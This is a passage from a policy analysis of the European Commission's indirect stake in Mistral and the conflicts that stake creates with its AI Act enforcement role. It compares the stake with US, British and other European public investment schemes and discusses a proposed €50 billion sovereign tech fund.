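The makers of such models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of models with systemic risk, whether open or not, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Some of Mistral's largest models may well be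 above the threshold.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The financial conflict is tiny. If Mistral had annual turnover equal to the $1 billion of recurring revenue it hopes to reach, the maximum fine would be:

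€860 million × 3% = €26 million

If the fund paid €300 million for its shares and the Commission supplied 40% of that, the Commission indirectly owns about 0.6% of Mistral. Its part of the fine would be roughly €155,000, and the fine would go to the EU budget. A decision to withdraw an important model could do more damage. If it halved Mistral's value, the Commission's €120 million stake would fall by €60 million, which is 6% of what it committed to the fund but very small next to the EU budget.

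The political conflict is more serious. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has presented the fund as one of her main projects, and Mistral is its best-known investment. A large fine would hurt a company the Commission had indirectly helped finance. If Mistral escaped a penalty that an American company received for similar conduct, the American company could easily argue in court that the Commission had favoured Mistral, whether or not the investment had influenced anyone.

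Several things separate the two functions. The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, under Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, while the fund comes from the research side, under Commissioner Zaharieva. EQT decides on the investments, and the EU's courts can cancel or change a fine. An independent scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a model. The AI Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of companies that make AI models, but it has no similar rule for the Commission when it indirectly owns part of such a company.

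The separation has limits because the commissioners take their most important decisions together. The Commission could easily improve this by publishing the size of its indirect interest whenever it opens or closes a case against a company in the fund. Outsiders currently have to estimate that figure, and the Commission could publish it without revealing anything useful to Mistral's competitors.

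Governments can favour a company without owning much of it. During the AI Act negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models like Mistral's, and Mistral also lobbied for lighter rules. Bpifrance had already invested in Mistral, but its stake was too small to explain the position of France, which wanted a national AI industry. In July 2025 Mensch signed an open letter from European business leaders asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's rules that November, long before the fund bought Mistral shares, so the investment can't have caused the proposal.

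Nobody appears to have formally complained about the Commission's interest in Mistral. Much more attention has gone to the conflict of interest of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, whom von der Leyen chose in 2026 as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice (Bertuzzi, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, 2026). The Commission responded that Snabe would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026).

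Four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU, wrote to the Commission about Snabe in June, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The Ombudsman began by asking the Commission to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The official case page, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), also lists a possible failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest.

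The case concerns one person's outside jobs and has no direct connection with Mistral. It does show that some organisations are ready to challenge the Commission over AI and conflicts of interest, so their silence on the Mistral investment is some evidence that they consider it a smaller problem. Or they may not have noticed it, since the Commission's interest is two steps removed from the company.

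### Intel, Britain and the other European fund

The US government took a much more direct approach with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of its shares, at $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price that day. The money came from support that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, so in effect it received shares for money it had planned to give away.

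The US government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business fell below 51%. That makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders. The Scaleup Europe Fund has not announced any comparable protection at Mistral.

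The Intel purchase was worth about €7.7 billion at the September 2026 exchange rate, more than the Scaleup Europe Fund's entire target. The price and terms of that purchase are also public, whereas the amount the fund put into Mistral is not. But the US government itself chose Intel, and it also decides on tariffs and export rules that affect Intel's competitors. This double role is the same kind of problem as the Commission's, with far more money involved.

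Germany had promised Intel a grant of almost €9.9 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, but Intel still abandoned the project in July 2025. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) includes the case in its review of earlier EU technology programmes.

Britain is somewhere between the American and EU models. Its Sovereign AI Unit, part of the government's technology department, has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The government appointed James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, to chair the unit and bring in outside experience. The department also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. The same department therefore promotes and tests AI, which puts the two jobs even closer together than in Brussels, though the Institute can't fine anyone.

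The second European Tech Champions Initiative moves towards less public control because, like the first, it is a fund of funds. The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) put total pledges at more than €10 billion in November. Seven countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain but not France, committed around €2 billion to the fund of funds. Fourteen institutional investors said they intended to direct more than €8 billion towards European innovation and scaleups.

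The €8 billion is much less certain than the €2 billion and overlaps with other announcements. In September, thirteen institutional investors had said they would invest in European scaleups, including through both the Tech Champions Initiative and the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026). Santander and APG, which manages ABP's money, are on the November list and also among the Scaleup Europe Fund's founding investors. Adding the two funds' headline figures could therefore count some money twice.

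Announcements differ widely on the initiative's size. In July, the European Investment Bank announced plans to mobilise up to €80 billion, with the support of all 27 EU governments (*Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders*, 2026). The September pact put the fund at €15 billion. Luxembourg is contributing €50 million out of just over €2.17 billion, according to Paperjam's *Tech Champions*. Luxembourg has used two tools that give it very different degrees of control, since Luxembourg itself chose Mistral but will have almost no say over where the €50 million goes.

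| Programme | Public money | Who chooses the companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | The government |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | A government unit |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €1 billion from the EU, €200 million from Denmark | EQT |
| European Tech Champions Initiative, second fund | About €2 billion | The managers it invests in |

### The gap with the American laboratories

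None of the European programmes is close in size to the funding rounds of the largest American AI companies. Mistral's €3 billion round was worth about $3.5 billion. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March 2026, 35 times as much. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, more than eight times as much, and its valuation has since risen from $380 billion to $965 billion.

OpenAI's round valued the company at $852 billion, the figure that Landauro and Howcroft still gave in September. It had sold about the same proportion of itself as Mistral did:

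OpenAI: $122 billion ÷ $852 billion = 14.3%

Mistral: €3 billion ÷ €21 billion = 14.3%

Mistral therefore sold at least as large a share of itself as OpenAI did. It raised less because investors think it is worth much less. A European fund can't close that gap by being a little more generous, because the $122 billion OpenAI raised is several times Mistral's present valuation.

At its €5 billion target, the Scaleup Europe Fund could buy about 0.7% of OpenAI, 0.6% of Anthropic, or nearly a quarter of Mistral. The fund is therefore large enough to matter to a company of Mistral's size, but far too small to pay for a competitor that matches the American companies' spending.

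### A fund ten times as large

In October 2025 the Commission hoped eventually to expand the Scaleup Europe Fund to €25 billion, according to a Bloomberg story cited in PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups*. In June 2026 it published measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package*). An accompanying paper acknowledged a "clear weakness" in funding and proposed letting the EU buy shares in energy, biotechnology and advanced technology companies. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technological sovereignty* called this a sovereign wealth fund.

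On 25 November, the Commission presented plans for a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies working on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. A Commission official said Europe lacks a public investor for sums above the Scaleup Europe Fund's €300 million limit, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The new fund would make these larger investments.

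Mistral's round is a good example of what the official meant, because the Scaleup Europe Fund was too small to lead it alone. A fund with €50 billion could have put in €1.5 billion, bought 7% of the company and led the round itself. Kitson (2026) reported in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* that the Commission wants substantial stakes partly to keep companies based in Europe. With stakes of that size, the fund would have a much better chance of getting a board seat or a veto.

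Gupta reports that the Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one, so about €43 billion of the €50 billion would have to come from private investors and about €7 billion from public funds. The Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to attract four euros for each one from the Commission. By August 2026 its private investors had supplied only about €1.3 billion, barely more than the Commission and EIFO together, which gives little reason so far to expect a six-to-one ratio.

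€43 billion is also a large sum for European investors to find. EU venture funds raised about €150 billion between 2015 and 2025, according to European Central Bank economists, so €43 billion is about three years of their fundraising at that pace. Foreign investors could help, but a fund with "sovereign" in its name can't rely on them too heavily.

Gupta argues that EU technology programmes have done well when the EU bought something itself or guaranteed a market, and badly when they relied on private investment. The EU's shared supercomputers are one of the successes, and the 2022 Chips Act is the main cautionary example. The EU directly managed only about 5% of the €86 billion that the Act was supposed to mobilise, and the Commission forecast that Europe's share of the world chip market would reach only 11.7% by 2030, against a target of 20%. Comparing a few programmes can't prove a general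 rule, since chip factories are difficult for many other reasons, but the comparison is a fair reason to doubt the €50 billion figure. The Scaleup Europe Fund is in a stronger position because it can invest the money it has already raised even if it raises no more.

The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund's public money depends largely on the next EU budget. The European Commission has proposed that the budget include a €450 billion European Competitiveness Fund, which would favour companies based in Europe. Virkkunen called the equity fund's €50 billion a "sufficient starting point", and French President Emmanuel Macron supports the figure. But the day after the Commission presented its plans, EU leaders failed to agree on the budget, and European Council President António Costa cancelled the second day of talks. Gupta expects the equity fund to be smaller and start later than announced, which seems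 right.

The Commission has not decided who would choose the companies. The current arrangement would be harder to maintain with stakes of a billion euros or more, because few companies are large enough for them and governments would have strong opinions about each one. The fund would then come much closer to picking champions than the Scaleup Europe Fund has.

State aid law could become a bigger obstacle too. Under the 2016 notice, money that several member states control jointly counts as state money. If governments contributed to the new fund and jointly decided how to spend it, each investment would have to pass the private investor test or qualify for an exemption. Virkkunen, who presented the fund, is also the commissioner responsible for the AI Office. If her department also oversaw the fund, the current separation between investing in Mistral and regulating it would largely disappear.
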